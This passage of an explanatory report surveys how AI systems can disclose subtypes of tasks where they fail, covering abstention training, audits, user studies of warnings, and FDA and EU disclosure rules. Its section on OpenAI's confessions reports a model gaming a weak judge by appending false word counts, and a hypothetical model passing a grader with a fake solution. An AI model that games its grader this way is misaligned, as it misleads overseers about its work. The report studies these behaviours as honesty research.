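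On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the share of questions the model answered wrongly from 79.1% to 8.9%. The share it answered correctly fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since that share was at most 20.9% to begin with, the model lost at least one in seven of its right answers. At least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

The protection against always declining also has a drawback on a weak subtype. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its attempts at a question and can't tell which attempts are right. With $c$ at 0.8, the simple reward is highest if the model always declines, but the GracefulRL formula gives the highest reward if the model answers half the time.

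Some of the caution carried over from mathematics to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable and underspecified questions about history, medicine and other topics, the average F1 score was 0.677 at the most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat version of a similar model. In Minesweeper, rewarding the model for stopping safely raised the share of games it completed from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut losses from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents, for which stopping safely might mean undoing half-finished changes.

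Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, got less encouraging results from reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B. None of the three changes they tested produced a consistent gain, though they had only 504 training questions. A separate program that judged the model's answers and released only those more likely to be right did better. On the trivia questions it was built for, it released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The original model, given the confidence threshold, answered 79.4% of questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. For every 100 questions, using the program therefore meant about 19 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones.

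On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, 43.0% of the released answers were wrong. Given the penalties for errors, the system would have scored better by never answering. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but the confidence levels it had learned on the first dataset did not fit these questions. Some answers marked wrong were correct but unexpectedly worded, though correcting those found in a partial review did not raise the score above zero.

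Terven and colleagues point out a possible reason why reinforcement learning worked poorly. The method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their scoring deducts a fixed number of points for every answer and adds one point if the answer is correct. If none of the sampled responses is "I don't know", the deduction is the same for all of them and cancels out in the comparison. A model that never says "I don't know" on a weak subtype therefore gets no training signal from those cases to start saying it.

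### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions separately from task performance. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it is instructed to report on its answer. It lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores this "confession" for honesty alone, and the score never affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on the task can keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

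Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Cheating then earns more reward on average. Lying in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is much easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones. If the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, honesty earns more reward than lying.

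One test used a judge that was bad at counting. A task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length, and the judge became worse at noticing failures as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, yet the model came to admit nearly all of its failures. Its reports were also usually accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it wasn't simply confessing every time.

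Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all responses, not of failures. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its failures.

The model could easily detect the word-count failure, since its reasoning before the answer noted that the counts "may not be exact". Models often don't detect their failures on a weak subtype. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. A model that misses a collapsed lung because there is no chest drain would probably report that it had looked for a collapsed lung and found none.

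The training may not correct this either. The judge doesn't need the right answer, so developers can use confessions on almost any task. But a judge that can't detect the mistake has no basis for marking down a confession that omits it.

Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession's fixed form may miss "unknown-unknowns", since a model might honestly answer only the questions it is asked. A model's written reasoning has no set form and may reveal more. Each confession also covers a single answer the model has already given, so it could flag a problem in that answer but not give a general warning. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's.

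### Giving a model its own audit results

An audit could find failures that the model did not detect. A developer could put the results in the model's instructions or train the model on them, so that it warns users about the subtypes of a task where the audit found failures.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the closest test. It asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. Most of these measured conduct, such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, but one measured ability in different academic subjects. Predicting those scores comes close to naming their own weak subtypes. When the models saw only a description of the test, their predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their real scores across subjects. When they also saw their results on other subjects, the correlation was 0.10. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting the models' scores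 as an outside analyst with the same results, reached 0.19.

The average scores of other models did far better, at 0.83, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. A developer who wants to warn users about weak subjects would learn more from similar models' results than from asking the model itself.

Across all the evaluations that allowed the comparison, seeing past results helped the outside analyst more than it helped the model itself, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.19, respectively. The useful information is in the record of past results, as Xiao and colleagues also found.

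Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could extrapolate from their record to new conditions. Repeating a known result is much easier, and a model with the audit in its instructions could presumably tell users that it is unreliable on X-rays without a chest drain. Giving that warning when a relevant case arrives is harder, because the model must notice that the drain is missing. This use seems to be untested.

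The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Learning to state overall rates did not help a model predict its behaviour when it saw the actual test questions, and no improvement carried over broadly to other evaluations.

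The same problem arises when developers use audits to repair weaknesses. Several systems described in *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) do this by training models on the areas where they failed. The paper argues that finding a weakness doesn't show which repair will work. If a repair succeeds, the old warning will discourage users from relying on answers they could now trust. A repair can also make another subtype worse, which the old warning won't cover. A developer who trains a model on its audit, whether to make it admit weaknesses or to repair them, has to repeat the audit afterwards.

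## Studies of how people use warnings about weak subtypes

Even an accurate, up-to-date warning is useful only if people act on it. Several experiments have measured how people decide when they get specific warnings, vague ones or none.

The largest study included almost no disclosure. In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took part in an experiment with GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* that about half developed ideas for a new shoe, a task that suited GPT-4, and did better work with its help. The other 373 got a problem designed so that GPT-4 would fail without a person's guidance. They had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet looked complete, but details in interviews with company staff changed the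 answer.

Consultants working without AI chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also been trained in writing prompts. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups falls just short of statistical significance. But the consultants who used GPT-4 wrote more persuasive recommendations. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the reasoning at 5.9 out of 10 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training. The advantage held even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand, so a manager reading their memos would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

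Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The experiment used a single problem chosen to make GPT-4 fail, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Newer models might also solve the problem.

*How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (BCG Henderson Institute, 2023) reports that the consultants who were warned that the tool might give wrong answers still did not challenge its output. The experiment didn't isolate the warning's effect, so it may have had some. But a disclaimer that applies equally to every answer gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so its AUROC for identifying wrong answers is 0.5, no better than chance.

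### Failures that people can learn from experience

People can sometimes work out a system's weak subtypes for themselves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this with a game where online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a button that gave the right answer but paid nothing, so accepting advice made sense only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so the only useful thing workers could learn was when Marvin failed.

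In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every object of one kind, such as small circles, and on no others. Workers earned more when one description covered all the failures than when two were needed, such as "red squares" and "small circles". They earned less when the objects had more visible features to consider. Even simple patterns took time to learn. One worker noticed that Marvin failed on small red circles but kept accepting its advice about small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to learn that colour didn't matter.

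Workers also learned better when Marvin's errors followthe pattern more consistently. They could still learn the pattern when Marvin failed on only 85% of the weak subtype, as long as it was always right elsewhere. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, they hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice. This may be partly because they had less to gain from learning the pattern, since trusting Marvin outside the weak subtype then earned them an average of 1 cent per object instead of 4.

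Bansal and colleagues conclude that two equally accurate systems can produce different results for the people using them. A developer choosing between such systems should prefer the one whose failures are simpler to describe and more consistent. Their evidence comes from only 25 workers per condition. They dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying, but this may also have excluded some who found the pattern hardest to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

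Learning from experience would work badly for scattered failures like those in *Humanity's First Exam*. It also depends on feedback after every decision, which few users get. And an update can make what users have learned out of date. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which a more accurate version of a system led to worse decisions because it made new errors on cases where people had learned to trust it.

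### Warnings attached to the affected cases

A developer who knows the pattern can warn users about it, so they don't have to discover it themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings with 225 online workers on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the same answers plus warnings about weak subtypes. The researchers used a mock-up AI so they could control where it failed.

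Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak subtype and one of five in another. For hotel reviews, the weak subtypes were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The warning appeared automatically on the ten cases in the weak subtypes and stated how often the AI was right, or which two categories it confused.

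On the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people working alone. They did no better on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks between people who had the AI with warnings and people who had it without them, which is the comparison that matters for disclosure.

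The clearest benefit came from a warning about two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and adding the warning removed this loss. Warnings had no such effect when people judged whether hotel reviews were truthful or deceptive. People working alone were right about only 56% of the reviews, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Yet participants shown the warnings could have been right on seven of the ten affected reviews by reversing the AI's answer each time a warning appeared, which they apparently didn't do consistently. People warned that an answer is probably wrong may also need instructions on what to do instead.

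Cabrera and colleagues also think the warnings made people more willing to accept the AI's answers on cases that had no warning. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy on those cases was not significantly higher with the warnings than with the AI alone. If the effect is real, it would be an advantage over a blanket disclaimer, which casts the same doubt on good answers as on bad ones.

### Lessons before use

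Another approach is to teach people about a system before they use it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that looks for groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little. A language model then describes each group, for example "driving on a clear and uncongested highway during the night". In a lesson, a person tries one case from the group, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then reads the description and advice on whether to use the AI for such cases.

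The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, with about 50 people in each condition. One task was to decide whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, and the other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Instead of the lessons, some people saw the advice on screen whenever a case belonged to one of the groups, and some had both the lessons and the on-screen advice.

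| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI and advice on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, lessons and advice on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over using the AI without them, the only significant improvement over that condition. People accepted the AI's answer with one click on 25.5% of the photographs after the lessons, compared with 16.5% without them, so part of the benefit may have come from using the AI more.

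The lessons made no difference on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 knew far more than the participants and often expressed doubt in its explanations, so people may already have had the warning they needed. Advice on screen seemed to lower accuracy on these questions, although the fall was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. People also took about six seconds longer per question when they saw the advice.

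Everyone who used the AI, with or without lessons, first read a card giving its accuracy on several kinds of photograph. The lessons therefore helped more than this written disclosure did alone. No group used the AI without the card, so the experiment didn't test whether the card itself helped.

Mozannar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants looked at examples from each group and wrote their own descriptions of where the AI failed. Only half of them described the groups accurately, and those people made significantly better decisions than the rest. The students had similar difficulty naming weak subtypes from groups of a network's errors. This is a good reason to give users a tested description of where an AI fails instead of examples of its mistakes.

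### Hedged wording and stated confidence

A flag on a single answer helps only if people interpret it correctly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
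| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied on "pretty confident" far more often than on "pretty sure", though a developer might treat the two as equivalent. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

The 4% figure shows how a flag can lead people to discard correct answers. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and says "I'm not sure" on the 50 that belong to a weak subtype, where it is right 60% of the time. If people ignore all 50 answers, they avoid 20 wrong ones and lose 30 right ones. That is sensible if they can easily look up the answer or if a mistake would be very serious. But someone who guesses instead, and would be right only 40% of the time, will make more mistakes than if they had accepted the system's answers.

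In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people on answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling which ones were right.

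The researchers then had the models write explanations that began by saying they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People judged the AI's reliability better in this subset. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and those answers were no more accurate.

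The likely reason is that they had no better source of answers than the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right on 33% of questions, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A specialist, or anyone with a textbook, could have made better use of the same warning. Hedges may also be much less informative in ordinary use than they were here, because a model's words often don't match its internal confidence.

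Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a more encouraging result in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, a preregistered study in which 404 people answered medical questions. When a fictional AI search engine began its answers with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. So hedging can improve decisions, but developers need to test the exact wording on users.

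### Recognising the cases a warning covers

In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, warnings appeared automatically on the right cases, so participants never had to work out whether one applied. A real system can do this only if it can detect the subtype. Counting the words in a hotel review is easy. The woodpecker warning is harder to place, because the researchers chose the affected cases by the true species, which a real program wouldn't know. The program could instead show the warning whenever its answer was one of the two woodpeckers, which would work if it confused them only with each other.

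Mozannar and colleagues' card on traffic lights had the same problem. It listed the AI's accuracy as 62% on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% on those with none. Readers could not tell which figure applied without knowing whether the photograph contained a traffic light, which was the question they were trying to answer. Other rows, such as the one for photographs with no cars, were easier to use.

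A doctor can only partly use a warning that a program "often misses a collapsed lung when no chest drain is in place." They can see that there is no drain, but they need the program to help tell whether the lung has collapsed. A better warning would depend only on what the doctor can observe: "When there is no chest drain, do not rely on this program to rule out a collapsed lung."

This version of the warning is usable, but it applies to many patients. Suppose 1,000 patients without drains have X-rays and 20 of them have a collapsed lung. The program detects 12 of these, misses the other eight (40%), and correctly clears the 980 patients without one. A doctor who follows the warning has to recheck all 988 cleared films to find the eight mistakes, which removes most of the benefit of having the program clear films. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every film anyway, the warning adds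 little work, because the radiologist only has to give the program's all-clear less weight.

A warning takes less work to follow when the subtype is rare and easy to see. In the small 2022 audit of the Adelaide hip model, for example, a doctor could have rechecked the six images of abnormal bones in a few minutes and might have caught three of the model's ten errors.

Adding a confidence score to the general warning could reduce the work of rechecking films for collapsed lungs. The program might flag 100 of the 988 cleared films, including six of the eight mistakes, and the doctor would then find most of the missed collapses with about a tenth of the rechecking. But if the program relies on drains, it may be most confident on the films it gets wrong, and then only the general warning about patients without drains would help.

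### Too many warnings

Cabrera and colleagues cite research on *alert fatigue*, in which people who see alerts continually begin to ignore them. They therefore recommend warning only about failures that are common or have serious consequences. A developer who publishes every group that an automatic search returns would go against this advice, and many of those groups may appear weak only by chance.

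The experiments on specific warnings were too short to measure this fatigue. Participants in Cabrera and colleagues' study saw ten warnings in about 15 minutes, and those in Mozannar and colleagues' study judged at most a few dozen cases. A radiologist might see the same message thousands of times a year, nearly always on a film that the program had read correctly, so ignoring it would seem a little safer each time.

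Lessons before use may last better than messages on screen because they don't interrupt anyone. Mozannar and colleagues' results fit this idea. Adding on-screen advice to the lessons did not improve accuracy on either task, and on traffic lights it raised the time per photograph from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds. But people forget lessons, and a lesson can't point to the one answer in a hundred that needs checking. Gans's estimate of the value of visible reliability assumes that people read the signal perfectly and always act on it, but participants in these experiments sometimes misread it and sometimes failed to act on it.

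## What rules, labels and developers' principles require

In those experiments, researchers already knew where the AI failed, so they could write the warnings themselves. In ordinary use, someone has to find the weak subtypes and tell users about them. Existing rules give most of that responsibility to developers.

The practice of publishing results by subgroup owes much to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed there that every trained model come with a short document describing its intended uses and its performance on different groups. One of their examples was a program that detected smiles in photographs. When it reported a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to break results down by equipment and surroundings, such as camera and lighting, but later reporting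 has concentrated on sex, age and ethnicity.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the US. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft advice for companies applying to sell a device that uses AI. It warns that good performance in some subgroups can mask poor performance in others, and that users may not be able to tell how a device performs on different subtypes of a disease.

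The agency recommends that companies analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, equipment and any other factor that might affect performance. The label should give performance for important subgroups, with confidence intervals, and describe all known limitations. If users can choose between several thresholds, the label should give subgroup results for each. Those results would matter for a program like the Adelaide hip model, whose weakness on some subtypes showed up in its sensitivity at the chosen threshold but not in its AUROC.

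The FDA asks for only "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, not necessarily enough for a statistically reliable result, unless the company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. So even if a company follows the advice, its published figure for a rare subtype could be too uncertain to be much use.

The FDA also describes how a device can seem more accurate by abstaining. Some programs reject images as low quality, but these may be difficult cases. Suppose two phone apps use the same model to diagnose skin disease, and the model is right on 95% of 900 easy photographs and 50% of 100 difficult ones. An app that diagnoses all of them is right 90.5% of the time. An app that rejects 80 of the difficult ones is right on 94.0% of the rest. The agency recommends that companies report how many cases the program rejects and recalculate the results as if it had got them all wrong, which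 would give the second app 86.5%.

All this is still a proposal. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, and companies can use other methods that satisfy the law. The FDA put finishing this guidance on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026. It is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. It published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, and the risks it lists include uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

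### What companies have published

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it allows onto the market. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023. Only 60 of them, or 8.7%, gave separate results for any subgroup of patients. Of these, 49 gave results by sex, 37 by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and five by body mass index. One gave results by skin tone and one by diabetes, the only disease used to define a subgroup. Subgroup results became more common over time, appearing in the summaries for 11 of the 437 devices cleared before 2021 and 49 of the 254 cleared from 2021 onwards.

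*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices listed by August 2024. Companies reported a clinical study for 505 of them. Of those studies, 145 included information on subgroups by sex and 117 by age. Information by sex was therefore available for 16% of all devices, compared with 7% in the earlier review. Newer devices may explain part of the difference, but Windecker and colleagues also seem to have counted any information about a subgroup, such as the number of women in the study, not just separate accuracy figures.

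Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company often doesn't need new clinical evidence, so it may have no subgroup results to publish. Other companies may have given the FDA results that don't appear in the public summary. Both reviews end before the FDA issued its draft guidance, so they can't show whether the guidance has changed anything. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 entries by 15 October 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, although some are repeat authorisations of the same product.

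Journal articles only partly fill the gap. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products. Of these, 392 gave the numbers of patients by at least one of sex, age and ethnicity, but only 77 also gave the product's performance on each group. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to give subgroup results than older ones, and studies paid for by the manufacturer were neither more nor less likely to do so.

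Walston and colleagues also calculate how badly a product could be doing on a group that nobody reports. If the overall sensitivity is $S$ and the group makes up a share $x$ of the cases, the lowest possible sensitivity in the group is

$$S_{\min} = 1 - \frac{1-S}{x}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For one chest X-ray product, the average sensitivity across studies was 84%, and women made up 47% of patients. Its sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%, even if it found every case in men. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These are limits and not estimates, and they assume that the disease is equally common in every group.

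Measuring the true figure takes many patients. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs about 139 people with the disease in each group. If a tenth of the patients tested have the disease, that is about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. For a clinical subtype found in 2% of people with the disease, the same precision would require nearly 7,000 people with the disease and about 70,000 patients in all, unless the researchers collected extra cases of the subtype.

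### Demographic categories and clinical weaknesses

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined products approved in Japan and found that no company reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity, but three products (15%) came with results for different makes of scanner. One program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon's. Its false alarms varied more, from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient depending on the make. A hospital knows which scanners it owns, so it could use these results when deciding whether to buy the program.

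The FDA's proposed categories are broad enough to cover many of the weaknesses that researchers have found in practice.

| Category in the draft guidance | Example |
|---|---|
| Disease variables | Small collapsed lungs, more than half of which Fujifilm's program missed |
| Hospital | Patients at Stanford, where the Adelaide model missed a quarter of hip fractures |
| Equipment | Scanner makes that give a lung-nodule program more false alarms |
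| Other factors that affect performance | Collapsed lungs with no chest drain |

None of these examples is demographic. The category in the last row could include almost anything, so someone would still have to think of chest drains. Olesen and colleagues' study showed that a table of results by sex would not have revealed the drains either.

Demographic results are still worth reporting. Hospitals usually record age and sex, so these breakdowns need little extra labelling, and people have a right to know if a product works less well for them. But a company that has completed its demographic table may not have looked for the failures that matter most to a doctor.

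### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this disclosure compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 13 requires the developer of such a system to give instructions for use to the organisation that will operate it, such as a hospital or employer.

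The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system's instructions to state its expected accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also cover performance on the specific people or groups the system is meant to be used on, but only "when appropriate".

The rule about circumstances may be the more useful of the two for weak subtypes, because a blurred image or an unfamiliar scanner can affect accuracy but isn't a group of people. The word "known" means that a developer who has never looked for weak subtypes has fewer to disclose. The word "foreseeable" partly reduces this problem, and other articles require testing and risk management, but developers could reasonably disagree about whether they should have foreseen that a program would rely on chest drains.

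In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Nobody can yet judge from practice how specific the instructions will be.

Article 13 doesn't cover most everyday chatbot use. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models to disclose the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, but this information need not reach the person typing a question.

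### What developers ask of general models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

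The ranking only puts outcomes in order, so it doesn't settle what a model should do on a weak subtype. If the model is right 60% of the time, answering confidently gives the best outcome in 60% of cases and the worst in 40%, while hedging gives the second-best and second-worst in the same proportions. The better choice depends on how much worse a confident error is than a hedged one, which the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose would quantify.

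In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about their confidence. It compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who would know the limits of their expertise. It also acknowledges that Claude's abilities exceed those of humans in some respects and fall well below professional standards in others, and that all copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. This comes close to describing a hidden competence boundary, but Anthropic doesn't list the tasks on which Claude is weak.

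Both documents mainly support flags on individual cases. A model can follow them only if it detects its own uncertainty, and a weak subtype is most dangerous when the model fails to do so. The documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. Both companies want honest expressions of uncertainty, yet Anthropic's models hedged far more often than OpenAI's in their wrong answers to *Humanity's First Exam*.

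Subtype-level results are more likely to appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes about tests of a new model. System cards typically give one score per benchmark, with a few breakdowns. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 (2025), for example, gave separate results for exam questions translated into different languages, and the model did worst in Yoruba. Yoruba speakers would have to find the table, but could then easily see that the result applied to them. Language is also unusually easy to report on, because the developer knows the language of every question. Before a developer could report accuracy on pictures with partly hidden objects, someone would have to label which pictures had them.

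### Whether the developer or the model should disclose

The strongest reason to make developers responsible is that they can test a system on thousands of cases with known answers. They can find subtypes of cases on which the model is always confident and often wrong, tell people before they rely on the model, and repeat the tests after an update. A regulator can also penalise a company for leaving out a known weakness, whereas nobody can hold a model to account for unjustified confidence.

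But the developer doesn't see the case at hand. Its documents cover only the categories it chose to test, and the person using the system may never read them. For a chatbot, no list of tasks could be complete. Companies also have a commercial reason to describe their products' weaknesses vaguely.

A model processes the individual case, so it can give a warning while someone is deciding what to do. It might flag a combination too rare to appear in any table, such as a blurred X-ray of a patient lying down, or a failure that nobody has named. But models are still poor at recognising their failures. The training that makes a model weak on a subtype can also make it confident on that subtype.

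A developer's warning and a model's own flags can cover different errors. The system in the earlier example makes 39 errors in 1,000 cases, 20 of them among the 50 cases of its weak subtype. A developer who knows of the subtype can warn users to check those 50 cases. Suppose the model also flags 95 of the other 950 cases, including five of the remaining 19 errors. Users who check all 145 cases could catch 25 errors. The developer's warning is far more efficient, with two errors in every five cases checked, but only the model's flags can help users catch errors outside the subtype.

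Developers can also present their own findings to users when a relevant case comes up. The FDA recommends that companies give people information when they need it, and suggests using on-screen warnings and the device's reports as well as printed labels. If software can recognise the subtype, it can attach the developer's warning to the affected cases automatically, without the model having to detect that it is likely to be wrong. The mock-up system in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment did this.

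A model's reported confidence will sometimes conflict with its developer's warnings. For example, the model may report 98% confidence on a case from a subtype that the developer has listed as weak. Users should normally give more weight to the developer's warning, because it is based on many cases with known answers. The exception is when the developer has also tested the model's confidence within that subtype and found that it separates right answers from wrong ones.

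Hospitals and other organisations have a part in this too, since a developer can't test its product on every local population. Disclosing a serious weakness may not be enough, whoever does it. The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant risk to some patients may not control that risk, and that poor results in a subgroup may limit the patients for whom a device is suitable. A developer that learns its program misses untreated collapsed lungs may have to repair it or exclude those patients from its intended use, rather than just add a line to the label and leave doctors to deal with the problem.

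## How a self-reported boundary could be verified

Users need a way to check a disclosure, whether it comes from the developer or the model. To make a testable claim, a model has to name a subtype of the task, give a rule for deciding which cases belong to it, and predict how often it will get them wrong. For example, a model that answers questions about contracts might state, "When a deadline depends on another clause, I get 30% of answers wrong, compared with 5% for other deadlines." A disclosure such as "I may make mistakes with complex images" can't be tested, because it doesn't specify which images are complex or how many mistakes to expect.

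The rule has to use features that people can see before the model answers, so "contracts that I misread" wouldn't qualify. The tester also has to record the claim and the model's version and settings before seeing any results, so that nobody can later redefine the subtype to fit the errors. Blandfort and Pawar took this precaution in their study of self-prediction. They chose their prompts using one part of the data, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the rest only once.

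### Collecting every case of a subtype

A collection of errors can't show that a model is weak on a subtype, because it leaves out the cases the model got right. This omission misled students who tried to name a network's weak subtypes from groups of its errors. Johnson and colleagues found that only 70 of the 136 student descriptions they could test (51%) were correct.

The tester therefore needs a sample chosen by the membership rule alone. A keyword search is the simplest way to get one, but it misses many cases. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of searching online comments for "muslim" or "islam", which misses comments that refer to Muslims indirectly, for instance by mentioning Saudi Arabia.

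Their program, SemSlicer, uses language models instead. The user supplies a description, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question about each text. It can refine the wording, with or without a person's help, and add a few labelled examples. A smaller language model then answers the question for every record in the dataset, whether or not the system under test got that record right.

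Yang and colleagues tried this on four text datasets containing 26 subtypes that already had labels. The average F1 score was 71.6% for the best automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the questions. Scores were lower for rare subtypes. For example, comments about men made up 2.5% of one dataset, and no version scored above 33% on them. The existing labels partly explain the errors, because 24 of 40 apparent false alarms that the researchers inspected arguably belonged to the subtype, such as a comment mentioning "scripture" in the group about Christians. Labelling 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per subtype, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers. Current models would probably do better.

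Even with these imperfect samples, the best automatic version identified all seven weak subtypes among the 26, with one false alarm. Cases that don't belong to a subtype usually make its weakness look smaller. If accuracy on a subtype is 60%, but 30% of the selected cases are ordinary ones with 98% accuracy, the measured accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 98%, or about 71%. Missing cases can distort the measurement more if they are the most unusual members of the subtype, since the model may do worst on those.

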